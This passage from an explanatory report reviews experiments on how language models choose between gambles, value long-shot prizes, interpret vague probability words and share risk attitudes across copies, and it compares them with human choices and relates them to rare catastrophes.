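Nearly all the evidence on numeracy comes from comparing people who already differ in it, so it can't establish that teaching numeracy would change people's choices. Numerate people may also be more patient or more interested in the task, and controlling for intelligence does not remove those differences. A proper test would randomly assign people to numeracy training and, months later, measure their decisions, preferably about an unlikely loss that they fear.

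Such tests are scarce. Kunreuther, Meyer and their co-authors noted in 2001 that a 1986 study had found that statistical training strongly affected people's reasoning in the short run. But they called the evidence on whether such training lasts and carries over to new situations "largely anecdotal". In 2019, the review *Numeracy and risk literacy* was still calling for interventions to improve numeracy, mainly in health and finance.

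Raising an adult's numeracy usually takes months of teaching, but developers can give a language model extra mathematical training and compare its choices with those of the same model without it.

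## Language models choosing between gambles

Ge and colleagues made this comparison in a larger experiment, in which 20 language models and 360 Americans recruited online chose between the same gambles. Seven of the models were widely used systems of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven were open models, which anyone can download and run. The other six were snapshots that the Allen Institute for AI saved while training its open Olmo models.

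### Three pairs of gambles

The gambles resemble well-known laboratory questions, with the numbers changed so that a model could not simply repeat an answer from its training text:

| First option | Expected payoff | Second option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

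Each pair appeared once with the sums as gains and once as losses. Some questions stated the odds, and others showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical reason. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times.

They compared the answers with always taking the higher expected payoff or the lower expected loss. This standard is sensible when the prize is 7 but less so when it is 5,000, because under Bernoulli's rule someone whose other wealth is below about 2,300 should take the sure 3,500. Departing from the standard is therefore not always a mistake, but it is hard to defend changing a choice when the options swap places.

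### Two groups of models

To measure similarity, Ge and colleagues calculated how often each model picked a given option in each version of the questions, then correlated those shares. A correlation of 1 means that two choosers' shares rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Correlations with the payoff-maximising chooser were as follows:

| Chooser | Correlation with payoff-maximising choice |
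|---|---|
| Frontier reasoning models | 0.86 to 1 |
| Frontier conversational models | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

The models fell into two clear groups. Frontier reasoning models chose much like one another, as did frontier conversational models. Correlations between models' choices were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups. The same split appeared when the wording of the instructions changed.

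Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models chose much like people, though the conversational models came closer. The best match was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, which scored only 0.42.

The figure of 0.14 for people also needs careful interpretation. Ge and colleagues think it is so low because they picked gambles that bring out the difference between human choices and payoff-maximising ones. If people had chosen between an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 and a sure 100, the figure would have been far higher.

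Conversational models were also less consistent than people. Their choices depended heavily on which option came first and on whether the sums were gains or losses. Reasoning models barely reacted to either change, and people were closer to the reasoning models. Some of the difference between conversational models and a payoff-maximising chooser therefore reflects unreliable answers, such as favouring whichever gamble comes first, rather than a human attitude to risk.

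### What mathematical training changes

The evidence about training comes from the open models, because their developers release several versions of the same system. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, has two versions of the same size (7 billion parameters), one tuned to follow instructions and the other trained for mathematics. The first chose like the conversational models and the second like the reasoning models. The same thing happened with a larger Qwen3 model and, for the most part, with Olmo. When the questions stated the odds, the open reasoning models had correlations of at least 0.98 with one another.

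Model size mattered less than this. Larger models tended to make choices closer to both people's choices and the payoff-maximising ones than smaller models did, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model was closer to both than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier conversational model.

The Olmo snapshots give a rough idea of when the difference appears. The developers first train the models to imitate worked examples, then train them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reward them for correct results. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the last two stages and suggest that the first is the main source of the difference.

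That conclusion is tentative. The 7-billion-parameter conversational Olmo model was built from the first-stage version of the reasoning model, so this pair may show further conversational tuning moving a model away from payoff-maximising choices, rather than mathematics moving one towards them. With payoff histories, the small reasoning model also became far more consistent from the first stage to the second, so the later training may have had some effect.

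Reasoning models usually work through a problem before they answer, so the paired comparisons can't show whether training changed what the model tends to prefer or taught it to multiply probabilities by outcomes first. If it taught the model to multiply first, the model may fall back on other habits when it doesn't calculate, for example because it has to answer quickly or because nobody has expressed the risk as a gamble.

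Asking conversational models to calculate was a poor substitute for mathematical training. Asking for a one-sentence reason moved most of them closer to the payoff-maximising chooser, but asking for a mathematical reason often worked less well. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may write longer responses without reasoning any better.

### Similar curves, different choices

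Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. They used the same weighting formula as Tversky and Kahneman, in which γ is 1 for someone who weights probabilities correctly and lower for someone who overweights small ones. When the odds were stated, people and most of the frontier models came out with nearly the same γ, even though they had chosen so differently:

| Chooser | γ | Decisiveness for gains | Decisiveness for losses |
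|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

The explanation lies mostly in the other two columns. Decisiveness, written β, measures how reliably a chooser takes the option with the higher weighted value. The chance of taking it is

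1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

Suppose the larger payoff in a pair counts as 1 and one option is worth 0.005 more than the other. A chooser with β at 1,000 takes the better option 99 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent at 96 and 50 per cent at 0.01. Two choosers with different values of β can therefore value every gamble identically, even though one almost always picks the better option and the other chooses almost at random.

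In the loss questions, people as a group split about evenly whatever the gamble. Ge and colleagues pooled all 360 people, so the even split could mean that individuals were undecided, or that half firmly preferred one option and half the other. A model's even split comes from ten answers by the same system, but the two kinds of split look the same in the table. An average insurance bid can similarly hide people who pay nothing and people who pay too much.

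Small differences in γ can also matter. In a choice between an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 3,500, the gamble is worth about half a per cent more than the sure sum under the values fitted to GPT-5.1. Under the values fitted to people, which differ only in that γ is 0.79 instead of 0.81, it is worth almost 1 per cent less. With the GPT-5.1 values, a highly decisive model would almost always choose the gamble, even though its advantage is tiny.

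The bigger problem is that three pairs of gambles cannot determine the shape of the probability-weighting curve. Ge and colleagues also fitted a second version of prospect theory, which gave GPT-5.1 a γ of 1.16 and a different curve for the value of money. Both versions predict the same choices in all three pairs, but they weight rare events very differently. A one-in-a-million chance is weighted at about 14 times its actual probability when γ is 0.81, and at about a ninth of it when γ is 1.16.

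The estimate for people is even less precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.79 runs from 0.01 to 2.21, and γ is 0.13 in the second version of the theory. Taken literally, 0.13 would give a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 5 per cent and an even chance a weight of less than 1 per cent. People do not weigh chances this way. Ge and colleagues warn that different combinations of parameters can fit the same choices, and that some estimates reach the limits they had set. They advise readers to rely on broad comparisons rather than exact values.

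The results from the payoff histories support that advice. In that format, each model faced 48 different problems instead of six, and the fitted γ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the three frontier reasoning models, compared with 0.92 for people. The change of format could explain part of this result, but the result would also be expected if the earlier 0.8 reflected the choice of gambles more than any attitude to probability. The table is therefore not evidence that reasoning models overweight small chances as people do.

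### Models that prospect theory doesn't describe

Researchers have disagreed almost from the start about whether prospect theory describes language models. A 2023 study found GPT-3.5 Turbo more economically rational than people. In several 2024 papers, researchers simply fitted the theory to the models of the time and interpreted the parameters. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first asked whether the theory fits at all.

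Seven models faced 35 choices that economists had devised for a study in Vietnam. In one series, the safer option is a 30 per cent chance of $40 and otherwise $10. The riskier option is a 10 per cent chance of a large prize and otherwise $5, and the prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 questions. Someone who maximises expected payoff switches to the riskier option when the prize reaches $150. Switching earlier suggests that the model overweights the 10 per cent chance, and switching later suggests caution about risk. A second series, with chances of 70 and 90 per cent, helps to separate these two effects.

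Wang and colleagues asked each model every question 256 times. They called a fit unreliable if the theory's predicted choice rates differed from the actual rates by more than 20 percentage points on average, and said it lacked explanatory power if it did little better than guessing. The fits for two of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, failed both tests.

The five models that passed had values of γ from 0.58 to 3.65, whereas the people in Vietnam averaged 0.69. At GPT-5-Mini's value of 2.89, a 10 per cent chance would count for about 0.1 per cent, compared with 17 per cent at the human average. If that estimate is accurate, GPT-5-Mini would nearly ignore risks that people overweight. But such fits determine γ only loosely, so it is safer to conclude only that the models do not share a common curve.

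Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off in the open models and told them to answer directly. They let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but forbade them to work out expected values. They wanted to imitate the quick, intuitive answers that experimenters seek from people, and they accept that the restriction may have held the models back. Their result complements the one from Ge and colleagues. Reasoning models that can calculate look much like the payoff-maximising chooser, and models that can't calculate do not settle into a stable human pattern. A direct test of calculation's effect would give the same model the same questions, once with calculation allowed and once with it forbidden.

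### Older models that grew more human

In an earlier generation of models, the more advanced ones seemed to behave more like people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 non-reasoning models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each model every question 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as judging a probability from evidence. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (meaning the usual human error) or neither.

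Newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the human-like answer on the preference questions, and about 41 points more likely to give the rational answer on the belief questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, while its predecessor did so on two. The four largest models always avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance outcomes must even out. This belief leads some residents to feel safe just after a flood.

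The preference questions included three on prospect theory. One offers a person who has been given $1,000 either another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. It then offers a person who has been given $2,000 a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final sums are identical, but most people take the certain option the first time and the gamble the second. The table gives the share of human-like answers from the four largest models:

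| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sums as gains or losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Losses weighing more than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Weighting of a very small probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to rare disasters. It adapts Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning or losing 5,000. Most people take the chance of winning but pay 5 to avoid the chance of losing. None of the four models made both of these choices in any answer. GPT-4 answered rationally 92 per cent of the time and Llama 3 70B 28 per cent of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave answers that were neither human-like nor rational. The trend towards human-like preferences therefore did not extend to the one question about a very small probability, although a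 single question is weak evidence of how models treat such odds in general.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made newer models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. Training on preferred and rejected answers had no systematic effect in the Olmo snapshots, which gives the first idea little support. But the Olmo models are much smaller and may have been trained on different kinds of feedback.

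Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by instruction. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational preference answers by about 4 percentage points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement on the prospect theory questions. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling the model to avoid the mistakes described there lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points. They attribute the drop to too much information, but the models may instead have reproduced the choices the summary described. Either way, warning a model about human errors does not reliably prevent it from making them.

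### Outcomes instead of odds

In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, every frontier model chose less like a payoff maximiser and more like people when given histories of past payoffs. These histories resemble the records a model would have to use to judge many real hazards. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also shifted a long way, so mathematical training alone did not prevent this.

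People moved in the opposite direction and came closer to maximising their payoffs when they saw histories. Part of the apparent convergence between models and people was therefore due to changes in people's choices.

Many models chose better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, which suggests that they were not simply limited by how much text they could process. But a longer record helps only if it includes the important event, and a one-in-a-thousand event is missing from 90 per cent of histories with 100 payoffs. A model that averages such a record perfectly will still miss the hazard, as will a person who has drawn too small a sample.

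Horowitz and Plonsky tested models that saw outcomes one at a time. They gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small conversational models from 2024, the same 100-round tasks as their human participants. Some copies of each model had the earlier rounds only as a running conversation, and others received the complete record again before every choice. The table shows how often each group chose the risky option in the two tasks with a rare event:

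| Chooser | Usually wins 1, rarely loses 10 | Usually loses 1, rarely wins 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini, running conversation | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full record | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, running conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full record | 74% | 16% |

The risky option was the worse choice in the first task and the better one in the second, so both models, like people, mostly chose as if they gave the rare event too little weight. In the first task, all four versions did worse than the people.

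The models reached this result differently from people. People became cautious again long after a loss, but the models showed no sign of this and mostly picked whichever option had given more points in the latest round. Across the four tasks, this rule matched between 78 and 91 per cent of the models' choices, compared with 67 per cent of people's. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. The main exception was GPT-4o mini with a running conversation, which in the second task usually repeated its last choice after a gain and switched after a loss.

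Even with the full record, the models did not simply average the payoffs and take the better option. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that this may come from how language models learn. The next word in a text usually depends more on the words just before it than on something fifteen sentences earlier.

Copying the latest winner is dangerous when disasters are rare because the rule ignores the size of a loss. An option that wins nine rounds in ten gets chosen nine times in ten, whether it loses 10 points or 10 million in the tenth. With a one-in-a-thousand disaster, the rule picks the risky option 99.9 per cent of the time. The models did not follow the rule perfectly, and the experiment did not include a reasoning model or test whether a larger loss would change the models' choices. The results from Ge and colleagues suggest that a frontier reasoning model would do better, but their task, reading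 a finished history once, is easier than choosing repeatedly while the record builds up.

### How rare and how large

All four experiments used odds and stakes far from those of a catastrophe:

| Experiment | Models | Lowest probability in a gamble | Largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 20 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 10% | Prize of $1,700, loss of $21 |
| Bini and colleagues | 12 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 at that probability |
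| Horowitz and Plonsky | 2 | 10% | 10 points |

None of the four experiments on models tested probabilities below 1 in 1,000 or put lives at stake. Three of them tested nothing below 10 per cent, so the gap between the odds tested and the odds of a rare catastrophe is even wider than in the experiments that measured people's decision weights.

A language model has no wealth, so losing 5,000 doesn't make it poorer and it can't be ruined. When a model isn't told whose money is at risk, maximising the expected payoff is a natural default. That would be a bad rule for someone who might lose everything, such as Bernoulli's merchant, because he would sail uninsured if he followed it, however poor he was.

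To test whether reasoning models make this mistake, researchers could state the merchant's wealth and vary it between questions. They could also make shipwreck a hundred times rarer to see whether a model had picked up probability neglect from human writing. Such a model would barely lower the highest price it recommended paying.

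## Language models with unknown odds, vague words and unbounded prizes

A language model could give Bernoulli's merchant good advice about insurance only if its answers took his wealth into account. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the St Petersburg game to 28 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and varied the player's stated wealth. Multiplying prizes by their probabilities gives no usable answer in this game, which is the puzzle Bernoulli set out to solve in his 1738 paper.

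### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected payoff is infinite, and someone who maximised expected payoff would pay any price to play.

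People usually offer a small sum to play. Half of all games pay $2, and three-quarters pay $4 or less. Bernoulli's rule also sets a low maximum price, $7.79 for someone with $100 in total and $14.24 for someone with $10,000.

Huang and colleagues asked each model for the most it would pay and accepted only a number. They asked at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models named a finite sum, with a median of $10. At the lower temperature, 25 did, with a median of $20.

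These bids look like the cautious offers that people make, but the models may have copied them from the instructions, which gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples of an acceptable answer. The two medians match the first two examples. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because another version of the question gave no examples and asked for the expected payoff first, and 23 models still named a finite sum, with medians again of $10 and $20.

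### The same game cut to 20 tosses

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses. A player who never gets heads wins 2²⁰ dollars, or $1,048,576. Each of the 20 tosses still adds $1 to the expected payoff. The chance of 20 tails in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, so that prize adds another $1, for a total of $21.

At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models fell into the class that Huang and colleagues defined by a bid of exactly $21, though a few of them may have given infinite or impossible bids, which the class also includes. The models were not a random selection, because Huang and colleagues had left out several open models, including Llama 3 70B, that could not work out the expected payoff of the original game.

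A bid of $21 gives tiny chances their full weight. Of that sum, $11 comes from games that last more than ten tosses, and one game in 1,024 lasts that long. A player who paid $21 would lose money in 15 games out of 16.

Raising a bid from $10 to $21 when the game is limited to 20 tosses is a mistake, whatever the player's attitude to risk. The 20-toss game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, so anyone who would give at most $10 for the original should give at most $10 for the shorter one. Under Bernoulli's rule, the limit lowers the price for someone with $10,000 by about one cent. Judging by the medians, roughly a dozen models or more bid no more than $10 for the original game and about twice as much for the 20-toss game.

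A model can therefore give a human-like answer without using a human-like process. A person might bid $10 because most games pay very little. A model might bid $10 because it learned from accounts of the puzzle that people make low bids, or because $10 is a common answer to questions about small bets. These processes lead to the same bid in the original game but can lead to different bids when the rules change, so testing a model only on the original could wrongly suggest that it will be cautious in the new version.

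### Bets with a stated fortune

Huang and colleagues changed the game in three other ways. In each case they defined an extreme answer, one that follows the arithmetic to its limit and ignores the danger of losing. The table shows how many of the 28 models gave it:

| Change to the game | Extreme answer | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | $21 | 25 | 26 |
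| $10,000 to spend on 100 plays | $100 a play | 15 | 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | All the money | 13 | 13 |
| A low-, middle- or high-paid job | An infinite sum | 0 | 0 |

Paying $100 for each of 100 plays would almost certainly ruin the player. To get the $10,000 back, the player would in practice need a single prize of at least $8,192, and the chance of winning one in 100 plays is about 2.4 per cent. Staking all $10,000 on one play is worse, because the player loses money unless the first 13 tosses are all tails, a 1 in 8,192 chance.

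Only five models did roughly what Bernoulli's rule recommends, bidding more when they had more money but staying well below the total. Ten others bid about the same whether they had $100 or $10,000. When the researchers described the player as a sorter of farm produce, a nurse or a computer systems manager, at most six models raised their bids in line with the jobs' pay.

These results are weak evidence about reasoning models, because Huang and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in most of the systems. They also didn't put the same questions to people, and instead based their standard for a human-like response on earlier research. Parts of that standard are debatable. For example, a bid had to fall when the game was limited to 20 tosses to count as human-like, although a person could sensibly leave it unchanged.

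Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" made the models somewhat more human-like. Across the four changes to the game, the number of human-like responses rose from 13 to 27 out of 112 at the lower temperature, but 73 responses stayed in the same class. In three pairs of Qwen models, the version tuned to follow instructions bid lower than the version without that tuning in about half of the comparisons, but most of its responses to changes in the game fell into the same class as those of the version without that tuning. Both methods were better at making bids look cautious than at making them respond sensibly to changes in the game.

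### Urns with unknown contents

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version of Ellsberg's urns, in which one urn's odds are unknown, whereas the odds in the St Petersburg game are known exactly. In a typical question, the model could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in unspecified proportions. Drawing red from either urn won $30.

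The models were open versions of Qwen3 (4 billion and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Most chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, compared with 61 per cent of people in a similar bet run by Kocher and colleagues. The conversational version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent between the urns, but Tak and colleagues found that its choices mostly depended on the order in which the options appeared.

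With reasoning switched on, the smaller Qwen3 model followed expected payoffs almost exactly when it was given the odds, which ranged from 30 to 70 per cent. If it had treated red and black as equally likely in the unknown urn, the two bets would have been worth the same. Its ability to calculate expected payoffs therefore didn't determine how it would choose when the odds were unknown.

The result shows a consistent preference for the known urn, but not necessarily a strong one. Tak and colleagues took each model's single most probable answer, so even a slight leaning would produce the same choice every time. They could have measured the strength of the preference by lowering the known odds until the model switched, as Kocher and colleagues did with people. Red was also always the winning colour, so a model that assumed the unknown urn held fewer red balls would be right to avoid it. Ellsberg's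 argument that the player breaks a rule applies only if the player prefers the known urn whichever colour wins.

The bet also had an even chance of a gain. People's attitude to unknown odds depends on whether they face a likely gain or an unlikely loss, so this preference is poor evidence of how the models would respond to a catastrophe of unknown probability.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotions change a model's choices, as they do for people according to the risk-as-feelings theory. When they told the smaller Qwen3 model to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was clearly worth more on average. When they instead added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity, it also became more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the payoff improved.

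In one published example, the model had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three or five, so the gamble was better whatever happened. The model correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but it chose to save one, reasoning that a frightened person would want certainty. This shows that a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the worse option. But it is a single answer from a model told to act afraid, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur or whether a frightening disaster would provoke them.

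### Risks described in words

Warnings about real hazards often give no odds. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", a phrase that can't be multiplied by a number of deaths to get an expected toll. A model that has to act on such a warning must supply a probability itself.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers between 0 and 100. Each model rated each expression ten times, and the researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

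On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" very close to 0, 50 and 100, but gave most other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

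Most models also assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. Petridis and colleagues point out that this could mislead a patient when a model writes that side effects are unlikely, because the patient will probably imagine a smaller risk than the model's own number. Conversely, a model reading a person's warning that uses these words would somewhat overestimate the risk the writer meant.

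For rare catastrophes, the imprecision of the words matters more than the difference between people and models. Suppose an adviser describes a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths as "very unlikely". The expected loss is 10 deaths. A model that read the phrase as 1 per cent would calculate 100,000, and one that read it as zero would calculate none. The models in this experiment had to answer in whole numbers, so they could not express any risk between 0 and 1 per cent. Even if answers could include decimals, a reader could not tell from "very unlikely" whether the writer meant one in a thousand or one in a billion.

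How a model reads a warning may also depend on what the warning is about. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Catarina Belem and others that asked models how confident a speaker was in a statement. The models gave a higher number for the same expression of confidence when they judged the statement true, and this effect was much larger than in people. A model that judges a disaster far-fetched might therefore understate how worried the person warning about it is.

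Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked it what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four of the smaller models, including GPT-5.4-nano, were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than a model that always answers 50.

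An error of 4.5 percentage points hardly matters for a 60 per cent chance, but it is more than four times the size of a 1 per cent risk. That error is an average over the whole scale, so errors may be smaller near the ends. Still, when one model reports a risk to another, using a number is much safer than using a word.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's, and it sometimes introduced new mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano once put "impossible" at 90 per cent after reversing the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1 per cent because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the question.

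### Ratings of feelings and the choices that follow

The size of a loss can be overlooked as easily as its probability. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a 50:50 gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as statements that a model produces on request, not as evidence that it feels anything.

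They fitted a curve in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount of money raised to a power. A power of 1 means twice the money produces twice the feeling, and a power of 0 means the amount makes no difference. The standard estimate for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88. When the nine models tuned for conversation rated one outcome at a time, their powers ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so their ratings depended only weakly on the amount.

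Marks and Vollberg gave two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, more to compare. In one version a model could see its own earlier ratings, and in another it rated all the outcomes together. The last column shows what each power implies for two outcomes that differ 60-fold:

| How the models rated outcomes | Fitted power | Rating of £12 compared with £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16 to 0.20 | about 2 times as strong |
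| With earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

The flat ratings probably reflect the lack of a reference point. If a prompt mentions only £12, it doesn't show whether that is the largest or the smallest sum in the experiment, so the model has little reason to place it at any particular distance from zero. The experiment on airport safety equipment showed that people have a similar difficulty. Rating the outcomes together lets the model spread its answers along the scale. It had the same effect when the researchers replaced the gambles with rises and falls in share prices.

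Marks and Vollberg also found that most models reported stronger feelings about gains than about equal losses when they rated them separately. Gemini 3 Flash rated the largest wins at the top of the scale and the largest losses only about halfway to the bottom. People in an earlier version of the experiment reported about equally strong feelings about both. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern as most models, although it had no tuning to please users that might have made it sound more cheerful. It may have learned the imbalance from human writing, where positive words are more common than negative ones.

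The models' ratings did little to predict their choices in a separate task, where they chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. Five of the nine conversational models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. Most models gave losses about the same weight as gains, whereas people typically give losses about twice the weight. A formula based on a model's own ratings usually explained its choices no better than one based on the money alone. Kimi K2.5 was a partial exception when it could see its earlier ratings, but a version of prospect theory fitted separately to each run explained its choices just as well.

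This weak connection partly reflects the tasks. A choice always involves a comparison, and the ratings also became nearly proportional once the models had something to compare. Someone who asked a model to rate the badness of two disasters in separate conversations might get similar answers even if one was 60 times larger, while asking about both together might bring out the difference. The study used bets of £12 or less, which are weak evidence that the same would happen with deaths. Every gamble was also 50:50, so the study did not test whether a model's reported feelings respond to a small probability.

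### Many copies with one attitude to risk

The insurance experiments showed that people differ widely in how they respond to danger. If many people rely on the same few models, their decisions may become more alike. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money between safer and riskier investments.

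In each task, the person or model chose how to act and rated the danger from 0 to 100. In the drone task, they gave the rating only after the flight. The researchers sorted the actions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve to show how each participant's actions changed with the danger they reported. The average height of the curve measures the participant's attitude to risk. This distinguishes a participant who underestimates a danger from one who recognizes it and accepts the risk.

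The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Part of the difference comes from sample size, because six random draws from a bell-shaped distribution usually span only about half the range that a hundred draws do. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's attitudes. Testing this would require comparing models before and after that training, which they didn't do.

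Within the band, five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The drone ranking of all six models agreed only weakly with the other two rankings, so a model's caution in one task is an uncertain guide to its caution in another.

Each model mostly acted the same way when a test was repeated. Sun and colleagues gave each model the same conditions 30 times, wiping its memory between runs. In runs where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported similar levels of danger, it chose the same category of action more than 99 per cent of the time. Grok 4 did so about 80 per cent of the time, and the other four models were in between.

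This matters when safety depends on separate judgments. Suppose a disaster happens only if two operators both dismiss the same warning, and each dismisses one genuine warning in ten. If their judgments are independent, both dismiss one genuine warning in 100. If the operators are two copies of a model that always decide alike, both dismiss one in ten, so the second copy adds no protection.

The same applies to many small decisions. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safeguard, usually about 100 will reject it. If they all follow one model's advice and face the same circumstances, the average is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 reject it and are left unprotected at once.

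Using several different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Two models can have a similar average attitude to risk and still err on different cases, and Sun and colleagues did not measure how often their models' mistakes overlapped. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, frontier reasoning models chose between gambles in much the same way, which gives some reason for concern. But the models could calculate the answers to those gambles, so agreement was often a sign that they were right.

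The narrow band also has advantages, since none of the six models was as reckless as the most aggressive people or as timid as the most cautious. The three tasks did not test whether the average human attitude is a good one for very rare disasters, because severe cases made up 20 to 42 per cent of the patients and the simulated market was turbulent about 40 per cent of the time.
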